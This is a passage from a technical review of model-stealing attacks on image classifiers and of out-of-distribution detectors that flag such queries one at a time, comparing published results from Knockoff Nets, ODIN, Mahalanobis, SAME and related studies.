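The attack may work less well when one network is pretrained and the other is trained from scratch. Oliynyk and colleagues found that a clone trained from scratch did better against a victim that was also trained from scratch than against a pretrained one. Atli and colleagues tested the reverse mismatch, pretrained clones against victims trained from scratch, and also got poor results. This agrees with the simplified case, in which copying is easy because both networks use the same features. If so, an owner who trains from scratch gains some protection. But giving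 up pretraining could make the owner's model less accurate, especially if they have few images of their own.

Knowing the victim's exact architecture seems to be less important. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a review of how researchers design and evaluate these attacks, says that using the same architecture gives the attacker an additional advantage, based on how often adversarial examples made with the clone also fool the victim (transferability). For accuracy, Orekondy and colleagues found that a ResNet-34 clone could copy a VGG16 victim about as well as a VGG16 clone could copy a ResNet-34 victim. More complex clones generally did better. AlexNet, an early and simple network, did worst, and the 101-layer ResNet and 161-layer DenseNet did best.

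### Probabilities or just the top class

Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 44 papers on copying image classifiers and report that every paper comparing probabilities with labels found probabilities more useful to the attacker. In the attack on the colon-tissue classifier in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, however, the clone trained on labels was 3 points more accurate than the one trained on probabilities, though both clones were poor.

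Studies differ on how much returning only hard labels helps a model's owner. Orekondy and colleagues used up to 40,000 random ImageNet queries to copy a Caltech256 classifier, and clones trained on hard labels reached 76% to 84% of the accuracy of those trained on soft labels. Atli and colleagues tested five victim models and found that using hard labels reduced clone accuracy by between almost nothing and two-thirds. To make the two studies comparable, the last column of the table shows hard-label accuracy divided by soft-label accuracy.

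| Study and victim | Classes | Soft labels | Hard labels | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orekondy and colleagues, Caltech256 | 256 | – | – | 76–84% |
| Atli and colleagues, Caltech256 | 256 | 68.5% (0.92×) | 41.9% (0.56×) | 61% |
| Atli and colleagues, CUBS200 | 200 | 54.8% (0.71×) | 18.0% (0.23×) | 33% |
| Atli and colleagues, GTSRB | 43 | 92.4% (0.94×) | 91.6% (0.93×) | 99% |
| Atli and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 71.1% (0.75×) | 53.6% (0.57×) | 75% |
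| Atli and colleagues, Diabetic5 | 5 | 59.3% (0.83×) | 54.7% (0.77×) | 92% |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of victim models. The largest loss was on birds, which Orekondy and colleagues did not test with hard labels. On Caltech256, the only victim task in both studies, the gap is smaller but still present.

The remaining gap may come from how Atli and colleagues set up this experiment. Their soft-label clones were mostly weaker here than in their main reproduction of the attack, with the bird clone reaching 54.8% instead of 70.9% and the CIFAR-10 clone 71.1% instead of 88.2%. They don't explain the difference, so their hard-label results are comparable only with the soft-label results from the same experiment. Whatever weakened those clones may also have made hard labels look more damaging.

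Atli and colleagues suggest that hard labels reduce the clone's accuracy more when the victim has many classes. The results for birds and Caltech256 fit this, but the traffic-sign clone lost almost no accuracy with 43 classes, while the CIFAR-10 clone lost a quarter of its accuracy with 10. *D-ADD* also cites a hard-label attack with generated images that reached about 93% of the victim's performance on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, although CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes.

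The victim's confidence could be another factor. If a victim gives nearly all its probability to one class, the soft label contains little more than the hard label, so removing the probabilities does little to weaken the attack. The retinal victim that Orekondy and colleagues trained was confident about every image, and the retinal clone in the table kept 92% of its accuracy. A bird classifier may instead spread its probability over many similar species when given an unrelated photograph. None of these studies tested this explanation directly.

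Truncating or rounding the victim's probabilities reduced the clones' accuracy much less than returning only hard labels. In the Caltech256 experiment by Orekondy and colleagues, clones kept 91% of their soft-label accuracy when the victim returned its two highest probabilities, 96% when it returned five, and 99% when it rounded every probability to two decimals. Atli and colleagues expect the attack to weaken against commercial services that return only their top ten or twenty classes. The Caltech256 results suggest that this effect would be small for a service with a few hundred classes, but they don't cover one with 10,000.

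### Classifiers built on vision foundation models

Both owners and attackers now have access to stronger pretrained networks. A vision foundation model is a large network trained on a huge image collection and meant to be adapted to many tasks. Raj and Varma (2025), in *Examining the Threat Landscape*, tested whether classifiers built on such models are easier to copy. They compared Vision Transformers (ViTs) pretrained on 14 million images in 21,841 categories with ResNets pretrained on the usual 1.2 million images.

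The victims returned only hard labels, and the attacker sent only 5,000 random ImageNet images, a twelfth of the query budget in the original Knockoff Nets experiments. The clone was a ViT-L/16, the largest model in the study. Both the clone and the victims in the table had only their last layers retrained. Agreement is the share of test images on which the clone and the victim choose the same class, whether or not it is correct.

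| Task and victim | Victim's accuracy | Clone's accuracy | Relative accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 80.7% | 83.0% | 1.03× | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-L/16 | 97.6% | 94.5% | 0.97× | 94.3% |
| Indoor67, ResNet-18 | 54.7% | 36.9% | 0.67× | 40.2% |
| Indoor67, ViT-L/16 | 87.4% | 59.0% | 0.68× | 60.5% |
| Caltech256, ResNet-18 | 67.8% | 47.4% | 0.70× | 46.2% |
| Caltech256, ViT-L/16 | 94.1% | 62.8% | 0.67× | 62.9% |

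Raj and Varma conclude from the higher agreement that victims built on foundation models are more vulnerable. They hypothesise that the victim and the clone share a rich set of features from pretraining. But relative accuracy is nearly the same for both kinds of victim on Indoor67 and Caltech256, and slightly lower for the ViT on CIFAR-10.

Higher victim accuracy could explain much of the increase in agreement. Oliynyk and colleagues found that clones reproduce a victim's correct predictions much better than its mistakes. If a clone matches 95% of the correct predictions and 30% of the mistakes, it will agree on 82% of images with a victim that has 80% accuracy, and on 93% with a victim that has 97% accuracy, even though it copies both victims equally well.

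Raj and Varma also retrained every layer of the victims, and these results support the accuracy explanation. The ResNet-18 victim's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 80.7% to 96.5%, and its agreement with the clone rose from 73.2% to at least 90%, even though the victim used no foundation model. Raj and Varma still report higher agreement for ViT victims in this setting, but clones of the four ResNet victims reached relative accuracies of 0.95× to 0.97× on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.96× and 0.93× for clones of the two smaller ViTs.

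There is stronger evidence that foundation models help the attacker. Against the same ResNet-18 victim on CIFAR-10, a clone based on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, reached 77.1% agreement, compared with 64.5% for a ResNet-34 clone. On Caltech256, a ViT-L/16 clone reached 54.9% accuracy after 5,000 hard-label queries to a victim with 74.4% accuracy. Atli and colleagues' hard-label ResNet-34 clone reached only 41.9% against a victim of almost the same accuracy, although the two victims were trained differently.

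Better pretrained networks have therefore eased some of the conditions for the attack, especially on simple tasks. A few thousand hard labels on unrelated photographs can now be enough to copy a ten-class classifier almost completely. On Indoor67 and Caltech256, however, the clones stayed near 0.7×, well below the 0.89× and 0.96× that Orekondy and colleagues reached with 60,000 soft labels. The small query budget is a likely reason. After Raj and Varma set aside a tenth of the queries for tuning, they had about 18 training images per class for Caltech256, compared with 450 for CIFAR-10.

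Image generators have also made suitable queries easier to obtain. Oliynyk and colleagues used the public generator Stable Diffusion to produce pictures resembling CIFAR-10's classes. Their clones, trained with at most 45,000 of these pictures and only hard labels, performed about as well as those from earlier attacks that used generated or unrelated images, with about a hundredth of the queries. The attacker must know what the victim classifies, which Knockoff Nets doesn't require.

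## Why the queries look out-of-distribution, and why defenders relied on it

Most images in a surrogate dataset belong to none of the victim's classes, and this affects the scores the victim computes. A bird classifier learns to score "sparrow" highly when a certain beak, plumage and outline appear together. A photograph of a sofa may share a colour with one species and a texture with another, so several classes get middling scores and none stands out. For example, the indoor-scene victim predicted 38% casino and 35% airport interior. Such spread-out predictions provide a lot of information for training the clone, but the owner can also use them to recognise the query.

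The owner can also look at the features that the earlier layers compute. The features of images from one class tend to cluster together, and those of an unrelated image usually fall outside all the clusters.

### Maximum softmax probability

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest of the probabilities that softmax computes from the raw class scores zₖ, called logits:

MSP(x) = maxₖ exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

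Suppose a victim classifier has ten classes. For a familiar image, one logit is 9 and the other nine are 2, which gives an MSP of 0.99. For an unfamiliar image, one logit is 4, another is 3 and the other eight are 1.5, which gives an MSP of 0.49. A detector that flags every image with an MSP at or below a threshold of τ = 0.9 would accept the first image and flag the second. Raising τ catches more attack queries but also flags more queries from honest users.

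*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed MSP as a score for detecting unfamiliar inputs. The paper measured detection with the AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random OOD image as less familiar than a random in-distribution one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and photographs of scenes as the OOD images, MSP reached 95%. The scenes still had an average MSP of 0.72, so MSP is a poor guide to how far one can trust a prediction, but it works as a detector because familiar images usually score even higher.

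Kariyappa and Qureshi applied this idea to model stealing. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and compared its MSP on three kinds of query. Held-out CIFAR-10 test images represented honest customers, CIFAR-100 images represented a Knockoff Nets attacker, and synthetic images represented a JBDA attacker. The test images mostly produced high values, while both sets of attack queries were concentrated at lower values, even though the JBDA queries start from real in-distribution images.

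The signal is real but noisy. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) tested MSP on the same pair of datasets with a different network and found an AUROC of 87.9%. A threshold that caught 95% of the CIFAR-100 images also flagged 43.5% of the CIFAR-10 images. A threshold low enough to spare most honest images would miss many attack queries.

### Confident answers on unfamiliar images

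Classifiers sometimes give very confident predictions for images unlike anything in their training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the classifier's maximum softmax probability (MSP) averaged 0.91. The Caltech256 victim made the same kind of error when it gave an unrelated ImageNet picture a 96% probability of being a tomato.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a classifier has two equally common classes and a single feature φ. Training images of class A have values around −1, and those of class B around +1, both with a variance of 1. The probability of class B is then

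P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2φ))

An image with φ = 1 is at the centre of class B, and the classifier gives class B a probability of 0.88. An image with φ = 10 is nine standard deviations from the centre of class B and eleven from the centre of class A, yet the classifier gives class B a probability of almost exactly 1. Softmax compares the classes only with one another, so an image that resembles neither can still get a probability near 1 for B if it fits B far better than A.

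*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that this problem is general. ReLU networks, which include the ResNets in these experiments, compute functions made of linear pieces. Far enough from the training data, an input that moves further in the same direction usually stays within one piece, so the gaps between its logits keep growing and the top probability approaches 1. Pixel values have fixed limits, so a real image can't move away indefinitely, but the result explains why an owner can't assume a model will have low confidence on unfamiliar inputs.

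This can matter a lot for detection. For the retinal victims, Atli and colleagues set the MSP threshold to flag 5% of honest scans, and it caught only 5% of the attacker's ImageNet queries, no better than flagging images at random. For the bird victim, it caught 39% of the attacker's queries at the same false positive rate.

Researchers have tried to fix this weakness by changing how the victim trains, how it calculates confidence, or which part of the network the detector examines.

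### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich trained classifiers to be uncertain about unrelated images. Their method, outlier exposure, adds a second term to the usual training loss:

loss = −log y_c(x) + λ · [−(1/K) Σₖ log yₖ(x′)]

x is a normal training image with true class c, x′ is an image from a set of outliers, and K is the number of classes. The first term rewards a high probability for c. The term in square brackets is the cross-entropy between a uniform prediction and the victim's, and it is lowest when the victim gives every class the same probability. For images, the researchers set the weight λ to 0.5.

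With ten classes, the lowest possible value of the outlier term is 2.30. The term would be 2.81 for an outlier with the same logits as the unfamiliar image in the earlier example, and 6.31 for one with the logits of the familiar image, whose MSP was 0.99. Training therefore penalizes confident predictions on outliers most heavily.

The owner doesn't need to know which images an attacker will send. Hendrycks and colleagues trained with outliers from a different source than their OOD test images, and detection still improved. For CIFAR-10 classifiers, with the detector set to catch 95% of OOD images, outlier exposure reduced the share of in-distribution images wrongly flagged from 34.9% to 9.5%, averaged over eight kinds of OOD image. The classifier's error rate rose only from 5.16% to 5.27%.

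The outliers must be varied, however. When the researchers used noisy copies of the training images as outliers, the classifier learned to recognise the noise and did no better on new kinds of OOD image. Varied photographs worked well, and 50,000 were nearly as good as a much larger set, so the owner can take outliers from the same public collections as the attacker.

Outlier exposure helped much less when the unfamiliar images closely resembled the training data. It raised the AUROC from 87.9% to 93.3% for CIFAR-10 classifiers tested on CIFAR-100, but only from 75.4% to 75.7% for CIFAR-100 classifiers tested on CIFAR-10. For a classifier of 365 scene types tested on photographs of 69 other types, the AUROC rose from 61.5% to 63.1%, still not far above guessing.

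### ODIN

An owner who doesn't want to retrain the victim can change the score instead. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, introduced ODIN, which divides the logits by a temperature T before applying softmax:

S(x; T) = maxₖ exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

In one of their main examples, T is 1,000. All the probabilities are then almost equal, but the small differences that remain are useful. At high temperatures, the score depends almost entirely on how far the top logit exceeds the average logit. In the earlier examples, this gap is 6.3 for the familiar image and 2.1 for the unfamiliar one, and their scores at T = 1,000 are 0.1006 and 0.1002. The detector can separate the two images with a threshold between these scores.

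Ordinary MSP loses this information once a prediction is confident. If the familiar image's top logit rose from 9 to 20, its MSP would rise only from 0.99 to almost 1, while the gap would grow from 6.3 to 16.2.

ODIN also changes each pixel by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises the score:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T))

The gradient ∇ₓ shows how the score responds to each pixel. Liang and colleagues found that this step tends to raise the score more for in-distribution images than for OOD ones, which widens the gap between their scores. The step requires an extra backward and forward pass through the network for every query.

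Liang and colleagues set the threshold to flag 5% of honest images. For one CIFAR-10 classifier, MSP then caught 65.3% of patches cut from Tiny ImageNet, a small version of ImageNet, while ODIN caught 95.7%. For a CIFAR-100 classifier and whole Tiny ImageNet pictures, MSP caught 17.8% and ODIN caught 55.7%. They tuned T and ε on 1,000 images from each OOD dataset. A real owner couldn't do this without knowing the attacker's images, but they report that the choice of tuning images appears not to matter. They also found that detection became harder as the OOD dataset became more similar to the classifier's training data.

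### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, looked at features instead of probabilities. They compute the average features μₖ of the training images in each class, and a covariance matrix C that describes how features vary around these averages. The score of a new image with features φ(x) is

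M(x) = maxₖ −(φ(x) − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (φ(x) − μₖ)

This score is the negative of the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, so a low score means an unfamiliar image. The matrix gives less weight to deviations in directions where training images vary a lot. If the features vary independently, a difference of 2 in one feature adds 4 to the squared distance when that feature's variance is 1, but only 1 when its variance is 4.

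In the two-class example, softmax assigns the image at φ = 10 to class B with near certainty. A defender can still detect that the image is out-of-distribution because its squared distance from the centre of class B is 81.

Lee and colleagues compared the scores on a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN house numbers as the OOD images. At a false positive rate of 5%, MSP detected 32.5% of the house numbers and ODIN 86.6%. The basic Mahalanobis score, which uses only the distance from the final features, detected 54.5%. The full method detected 96.4%, and much of its success came from adding small pixel changes like ODIN's and combining distances from several layers.

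On real attack queries, the best score depends on the victim. Atli and colleagues found that in the retinal experiment where MSP caught 5% of ImageNet queries, ODIN caught 49% and Mahalanobis distance caught 99%. For the bird victim, Mahalanobis distance was the worst of the three, catching 12% compared with ODIN's 43%. An owner would have to test the scores on their own classifier before choosing one.

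### How current detectors perform

Benchmarks now separate near-OOD from far-OOD images. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025), a survey, describes near-OOD images as semantically similar to the training data but from unseen classes, and far-OOD images as substantially different in content or domain. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 images are near-OOD, while handwritten digits and house numbers are far-OOD. The CIFAR-100 queries that Kariyappa and Qureshi used against a CIFAR-10 victim are therefore among the harder ones to detect.

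Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, tested detectors on OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark. Their own method, AOE, modifies outlier exposure by training the classifier towards a softened version of its own prediction instead of a completely flat one, so it can still rate a school bus as more like a truck than a cat. The table shows the average AUROC on each group of test images. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

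| Classifier's training data | OOD images | MSP | Outlier exposure | AOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.0% | 94.8% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.3% | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.8% | 81.4% | 86.0% |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 83.3% | 84.5% | 85.6% |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 90.1% | 88.2% | 89.2% |

Outlier exposure clearly improved on MSP for the small CIFAR images but hardly helped on ImageNet-200, where it did slightly worse than MSP on far images. T2FNorm, which changes training without using outliers, did better there, with 93.4%. With the CIFAR-100 classifier, outlier exposure did better on near images than on far ones, contrary to the usual pattern. This is probably because the training outliers came from the same source as Tiny ImageNet, one of the near test sets, although the categories didn't overlap. If so, outlier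 exposure works best when the owner's outliers resemble the attacker's queries.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss many OOD images. In Lee and colleagues' test, MSP had an AUROC of 89.9% but caught only a third of the OOD images at a false positive rate of 5%. Wan and colleagues report that AOE missed 17.4% of near images for CIFAR-10 and 50.8% for ImageNet-200, with thresholds that accepted 95% of honest images.

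Newer pretrained networks still have difficulty with images that resemble the training data. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) tests a detector based on CLIP. For CIFAR-10, the detector separated handwritten digits perfectly but scored only 91.8% on CIFAR-100. With the full 1,000-class ImageNet as the training data, it scored 96.7% on pictures of textures, which are far from ImageNet, and 84.2% on NINCO, a near-OOD set. Mahalanobis distance has the same basic problem. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that it scored 91.2% on house numbers and 83.6% on CIFAR-100.

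These results suggest that detection should work best for owners of narrow classifiers. ImageNet photographs look very different from retinal scans and traffic signs, but many resemble the everyday objects in Caltech256. Some show the same kinds of objects. OOD benchmarks omit this case because their OOD images come from unseen classes.

### Why this became the usual defence

The defence assumes that the attacker has limited data and so has to send images that tend to be OOD. Kariyappa and Qureshi went further, claiming that all existing attacks query with OOD inputs. That is too strong, since Orekondy and colleagues had already copied a face-analysis service by sending it faces, but it does describe the standard Knockoff Nets experiments with random images.

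Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) say in *MISLEADER* that most existing defences still assume attackers' queries are out-of-distribution, because APIs reveal little beyond their predictions and companies keep their training data confidential. Cheng and colleagues consider this assumption increasingly unreliable, because both models and attackers now draw on broad public data.

A defence that acts only on OOD queries should also spare honest customers, since it leaves ordinary predictions unchanged. Distorting every prediction would make the service worse for everyone. If a customer uploads a photo of a cat to a dog-breed classifier, a false answer does little harm because no breed would be correct.

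Detectors flag some in-distribution images from honest customers, but the resulting loss in accuracy can be smaller than the false positive rate. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that MSP also tends to be lower on images that a classifier gets wrong, so an MSP detector will disproportionately flag images that the classifier would have gotten wrong anyway.

A per-query detector needs no record of past queries. Kariyappa and Qureshi argue that storing every customer's history makes a defence harder to scale. They also point out that comparing successive queries does little to detect a surrogate-dataset attack, because the images are unrelated natural photographs. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is especially convenient because the victim has already computed the probabilities.

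Judging each image separately also means an attacker gains nothing by spreading queries over many accounts, which is called a Sybil attack. Suppose an attacker divides 60,000 queries among 600 accounts. An account-level detector has only 100 queries from each account to analyze, but a per-query detector with a true positive rate of 90% still flags 54,000. Atli and colleagues give this as an advantage of detectors that keep no history. The advantage holds only if the owner responds to individual queries, by refusing them or answering them falsely. An owner who blocks accounts with many flagged queries still has to track accounts.

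The assumption has also spread beyond image classifiers. Wen, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming*, protect networks that classify graphs, such as graphs of social connections. They assume the defender knows that attack queries are likely to be OOD and has a separate set of OOD graphs for adjusting the defence. They also chose a design without query logs, partly because a detector that waits for suspicious patterns to build up doesn't protect the model from the attacker's early queries.

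## Detectors that judge each query on its own

A per-query detector can use a score that the victim already computes, such as MSP, or a separate model that the owner builds to detect attacks. MSP missed most of the attack queries sent to the bird and retinal victims. Atli and colleagues did much better with a second classifier that only distinguishes the victim's kind of image from everything else.

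### A filter in front of the victim

The filter receives each image before the victim does and labels it in-distribution or OOD. To build it, the owner takes a public ResNet-101 pretrained on ImageNet, replaces the last layer with logistic regression, and freezes the rest. The new layer takes the 2,048 features that the frozen layers compute and returns the probability that the image is OOD. Because only the new layer is trained, the owner can compute the features of all the training images once, after which training takes minutes on an ordinary processor.

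Atli and colleagues trained the filter with the victim's training images as in-distribution examples and 90,000 ImageNet images, 90 from each category, as OOD examples. In the tests, the victim's held-out images represented honest customers' queries. The attacker's queries were either 10,000 other ImageNet images or 20,000 images from OpenImages, which was not used to train the filter.

They chose this design by comparing several networks on the bird victim. Networks trained from scratch caught 86% to 95% of the attack queries but also flagged 17% to 20% of legitimate queries. With frozen pretrained networks, the false positive rate fell from 16% with 18 layers to 11% with 34 and 7% with 101, and a 152-layer network did no better. Pretrained features probably help because half the task is recognising ImageNet photographs, which the network was originally trained to do.

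The table shows the results for ImageNet queries. The last three columns give the true positive rates of the older scores, with thresholds set to match the filter's true negative rate.

| Victim's training data | Filter, true positive rate | Filter, true negative rate | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic5 | 99% | 99% | 1% | 25% | 98% |
| GTSRB | 99% | 99% | 42% | 56% | 71% |
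| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 96% | 28% | 54% | 89% |
| CUBS200 | 93% | 93% | 48% | 54% | 19% |
| Caltech256 | 63% | 56% | 87% | 88% | 59% |

On every task except Caltech256, the filter caught more attack queries than the other scores. Mahalanobis distance came close on retinal scans and CIFAR-10 but did badly on birds. The filter worked on all four tasks, so an owner who uses it has less need to find out which score suits their model.

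On Caltech256, the filter flagged 63% of the attack queries and 44% of the honest ones. Random flagging at the same false positive rate would have caught 44% of the attack queries, so the filter did better than chance, but Atli and colleagues judge it unsuitable for deployment. MSP and ODIN caught more attack queries at that false positive rate, but when the researchers limited false positives to 5%, neither caught more than 13%.

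### Why narrow tasks are easier to guard

Logistic regression can draw only one flat boundary in feature space to separate the victim's images from all others. Retinal scans all look alike, and nothing in ImageNet resembles them, so their features lie close together and far from the rest, and a flat boundary separates them easily. It also easily separates traffic signs, which are nearly as distinctive.

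Many images in Caltech256 show the same everyday objects as ImageNet's, so the two datasets cover much of the same space. If an honest customer and an attacker both send a photograph of a common object, the filter can't use the subject matter to tell them apart. A larger network or more training images can't solve this problem, because the two groups of queries overlap.

Atli and colleagues' data preparation may have added to the false positives. Before training the filter, they removed the in-distribution examples of classes that the victim shares with ImageNet. If the honest test images still included those classes, the filter was trained on such objects only as OOD examples. That could explain many of its mistakes on honest Caltech256 images, but not the 37% of attack queries that it missed.

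Birds fall between these extremes because ImageNet covers almost none of the victim's species but contains many images of other birds, which a filter can easily mistake for a customer's queries. The test sample was spread evenly over ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so most of it showed no birds. The 93% true positive rate therefore applies to random queries and would probably be lower for adaptive ones.

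### Recognising the dataset instead of the task

CIFAR-10 doesn't fit this explanation well. Its ten classes include cats, dogs and trucks, all common in ImageNet, yet the filter correctly classified 96% of each group. Image quality may be the reason. Atli and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 pictures to 224 pixels square for the pretrained networks, which makes them blurry. The filter could have separated blurry pictures from sharp ones without learning much about their subjects. If so, it might flag a sharp photograph of a truck from an honest customer.

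The researchers acknowledge that many benchmark datasets have recognisable characteristics and don't represent real-world images. They took their honest queries from the same dataset as the filter's in-distribution examples, so the test doesn't show how the filter would treat pictures from a new camera or clinic. *D-ADD* also argues that honest queries can differ more from the training data than some attack queries do, which makes per-query detectors raise too many false alarms. The true negative rates in the table are therefore probably higher than an owner would see in practice.

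The attack queries were also close to the filter's training examples, because ImageNet supplied both the training outliers and the main set of test queries. The OpenImages test partly addresses this concern, since the true positive rate stayed the same on four of the victims and was 61% on Caltech256. But OpenImages also consists mainly of everyday photographs. The results show that the filter generalises from one large photo collection to another, which covers the standard form of Knockoff Nets. They are little evidence of how it would handle other kinds of queries, such as drawings or medical images, and Hendrycks and colleagues had already shown that the choice of outliers matters.

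### Detecting unfamiliar images by reconstruction

A detector trained only on the owner's images avoids the problem of choosing outliers. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SAME*, built one around a masked autoencoder. This network receives an image with parts hidden, compresses what is left into a short code, and tries to rebuild the complete picture:

x̂ = g(f(b ⊙ x))

The mask b is 0 at hidden pixels and 1 at visible ones, and ⊙ multiplies the image and the mask pixel by pixel. The encoder f produces the code, which the decoder g turns into the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂ over the victim's training images. An autoencoder trained on birds learns to fill in missing feathers and beaks, but not missing parts of sofas, so a large reconstruction error suggests that an image is unlike the training images.

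Reconstruction error alone misses the JBDA attack because its queries are slightly altered copies of real in-distribution images, which the autoencoder rebuilds almost as well as honest queries. Xie and colleagues added an auxiliary model with the same architecture as the victim. It takes only reconstructions as input and is trained to match the victim's predictions on the original images. For an honest query, the two models should agree. Reconstruction tends to disturb the small changes in a JBDA query, which are chosen to affect a classifier's output, so the models disagree more.

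The anomaly score combines the two signals:

S(x) = α · ‖x − x̂‖² + (1 − α) · ‖F_V(x) − F_aux(x̂)‖²

F_V(x) is the victim's prediction for the query, F_aux(x̂) is the auxiliary model's prediction for the reconstruction, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Suppose α is 0.5 and a familiar image has a reconstruction error of 0.02. The victim predicts 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and the auxiliary model predicts 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05. The squared difference between the predictions is 0.005, so the score is 0.0125. An unfamiliar image might have a reconstruction error of 0.10. If the victim predicts 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the auxiliary model predicts 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the squared difference is 0.18 and the score is 0.14. A threshold between the two scores would flag only the unfamiliar image.

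Both networks learn only what the victim's own images look like and how the victim responds to them, so training them requires no examples of an attack. The owner can also choose a threshold using only honest images, for instance one that flags 5% of them, but this doesn't show how many attack queries the threshold will catch.

SAME also leaves the victim unchanged. In the comparison by Xie and colleagues, the unchanged victim had an accuracy of 83.3%, while outlier exposure reduced it to 80.8%. That is a much larger loss than Hendrycks and colleagues reported, so the size of the loss may depend on how the owner trains the model. SAME adds computation, since every query has to pass through the autoencoder and the auxiliary model as well as the victim.

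### How well reconstruction works

Xie and colleagues compared SAME with outlier exposure and an ensemble defence, in which the owner trains several models to disagree about outliers and treats disagreement as a warning. The table gives the AUROC, followed in brackets by the false positive rate when the threshold catches 95% of the attack queries. DFME is an attack that uses generated images.

| Victim | Attack queries | SAME | Outlier exposure | Ensemble |
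|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Knockoff Nets, EMNIST digits | 99.4% (1.3%) | 91.8% (43.6%) | 86.0% (64.2%) |
| CIFAR-10 | Knockoff Nets, CIFAR-100 | 84.0% (44.0%) | 77.4% (60.8%) | 71.7% (72.5%) |
| CIFAR-10 | JBDA | 80.9% (56.7%) | 74.5% (64.4%) | 73.6% (71.4%) |
| CIFAR-10 | DFME | 97.6% (12.5%) | 74.0% (44.3%) | 80.4% (49.7%) |

(For Knockoff Nets on CIFAR-10, the paper's text gives an AUROC of 92.5%, but its results table has 84.0%, and a test with more queries gave 83.8%.)

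SAME did better than both alternatives in every row, but only its MNIST result is good enough for an owner to act on single queries. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 44% of honest queries when set to catch 95% of the Knockoff Nets queries. The filter by Atli and colleagues had a false positive rate of only 4% on CIFAR-10, but it was tested on easier queries. SAME had to detect CIFAR-100 pictures, which are as small as CIFAR-10's and show similar subjects, so it couldn't rely on differences in size or sharpness.

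The MNIST result has a different weakness, because the attacker's EMNIST images were also handwritten digits from 0 to 9, the victim's own classes. SAME must have separated the two sets by how the digits were drawn or processed, so it could also flag an honest customer whose scanner produces slightly different images.

The tests cover only the MNIST and CIFAR-10 victims, which both classify very small images. They don't include anything like the bird or retinal classifiers, whose owners might have the most to lose from copying. Reconstruction might work well for those classifiers, because an autoencoder should easily learn a narrow set of similar images, but these tests can't confirm that.

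### Newer detectors aimed at generated images

More recent work on per-query detection has focused on attackers who generate their query images. *Model-Guardian* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looks for traces that image generators leave behind. A generator builds a picture by repeatedly enlarging a small grid of numbers, which produces faint irregularities that real photographs lack.

To bring out these traces, Model-Guardian passes each query through a frozen network trained to tell real pictures of bedrooms from generated ones. It computes how the sum of the network's outputs would change with each pixel. The resulting map suppresses most of the image's content and preserves the traces. The map goes to three classifiers, each trained on images from a different type of generator, and Model-Guardian flags the query if any of the three does.

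Averaged over seven attacks, the detector caught 94.9% of the generated queries at a false positive rate of 4.1%. Without the conversion to maps, it caught 72.5% at a false positive rate of 8.0%. These rates are for single images, whereas the paper's headline comparisons use batches of 50 or 500 queries, which are easier to classify.

The method is meant for generated queries, not surrogate datasets. Some of the real images used to train the detector came from ImageNet, so it learned to accept the kind of photograph that Knockoff Nets sends. Yang and colleagues chose generated queries because they consider them more practical for an attacker than public images, which can differ a lot from private training data. But their CIFAR-10 attackers had budgets of 20 million queries, so attacks with surrogate datasets still need fewer queries. They suggest that an owner could use a different detector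 to cover such attacks.

Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *FlowGuard*, estimate how probable each query is under a model of the owner's data. Their model is a continuous normalizing flow, a network that learns to turn random noise gradually into realistic images by a reversible process. Running the process backwards from a query x leads to a point z₀ in the noise, from which the detector computes

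log p(x) = log p₀(z₀) − ∫₀¹ tr(∂f/∂z) dt

Here p₀ is the known distribution of the noise, and f describes how the flow moves points. The integral corrects for how much the flow stretches or compresses space. The detector blocks a query if log p(x) falls below a threshold set using honest users' images.

FlowGuard is intended for systems that detect intrusions into energy networks, but the published test used a CIFAR-10 classifier. With 200 generated and 200 legitimate queries, it caught 96.5% of the queries from MAZE and 100% of those from another generator attack, DisGUIDE, at a false positive rate of 17%. The 17% partly reflects the choice of threshold, because the AUROC for DisGUIDE was 100%, which means another threshold would have caught all the DisGUIDE queries in that sample with no false positives. Each figure comes from a single run.

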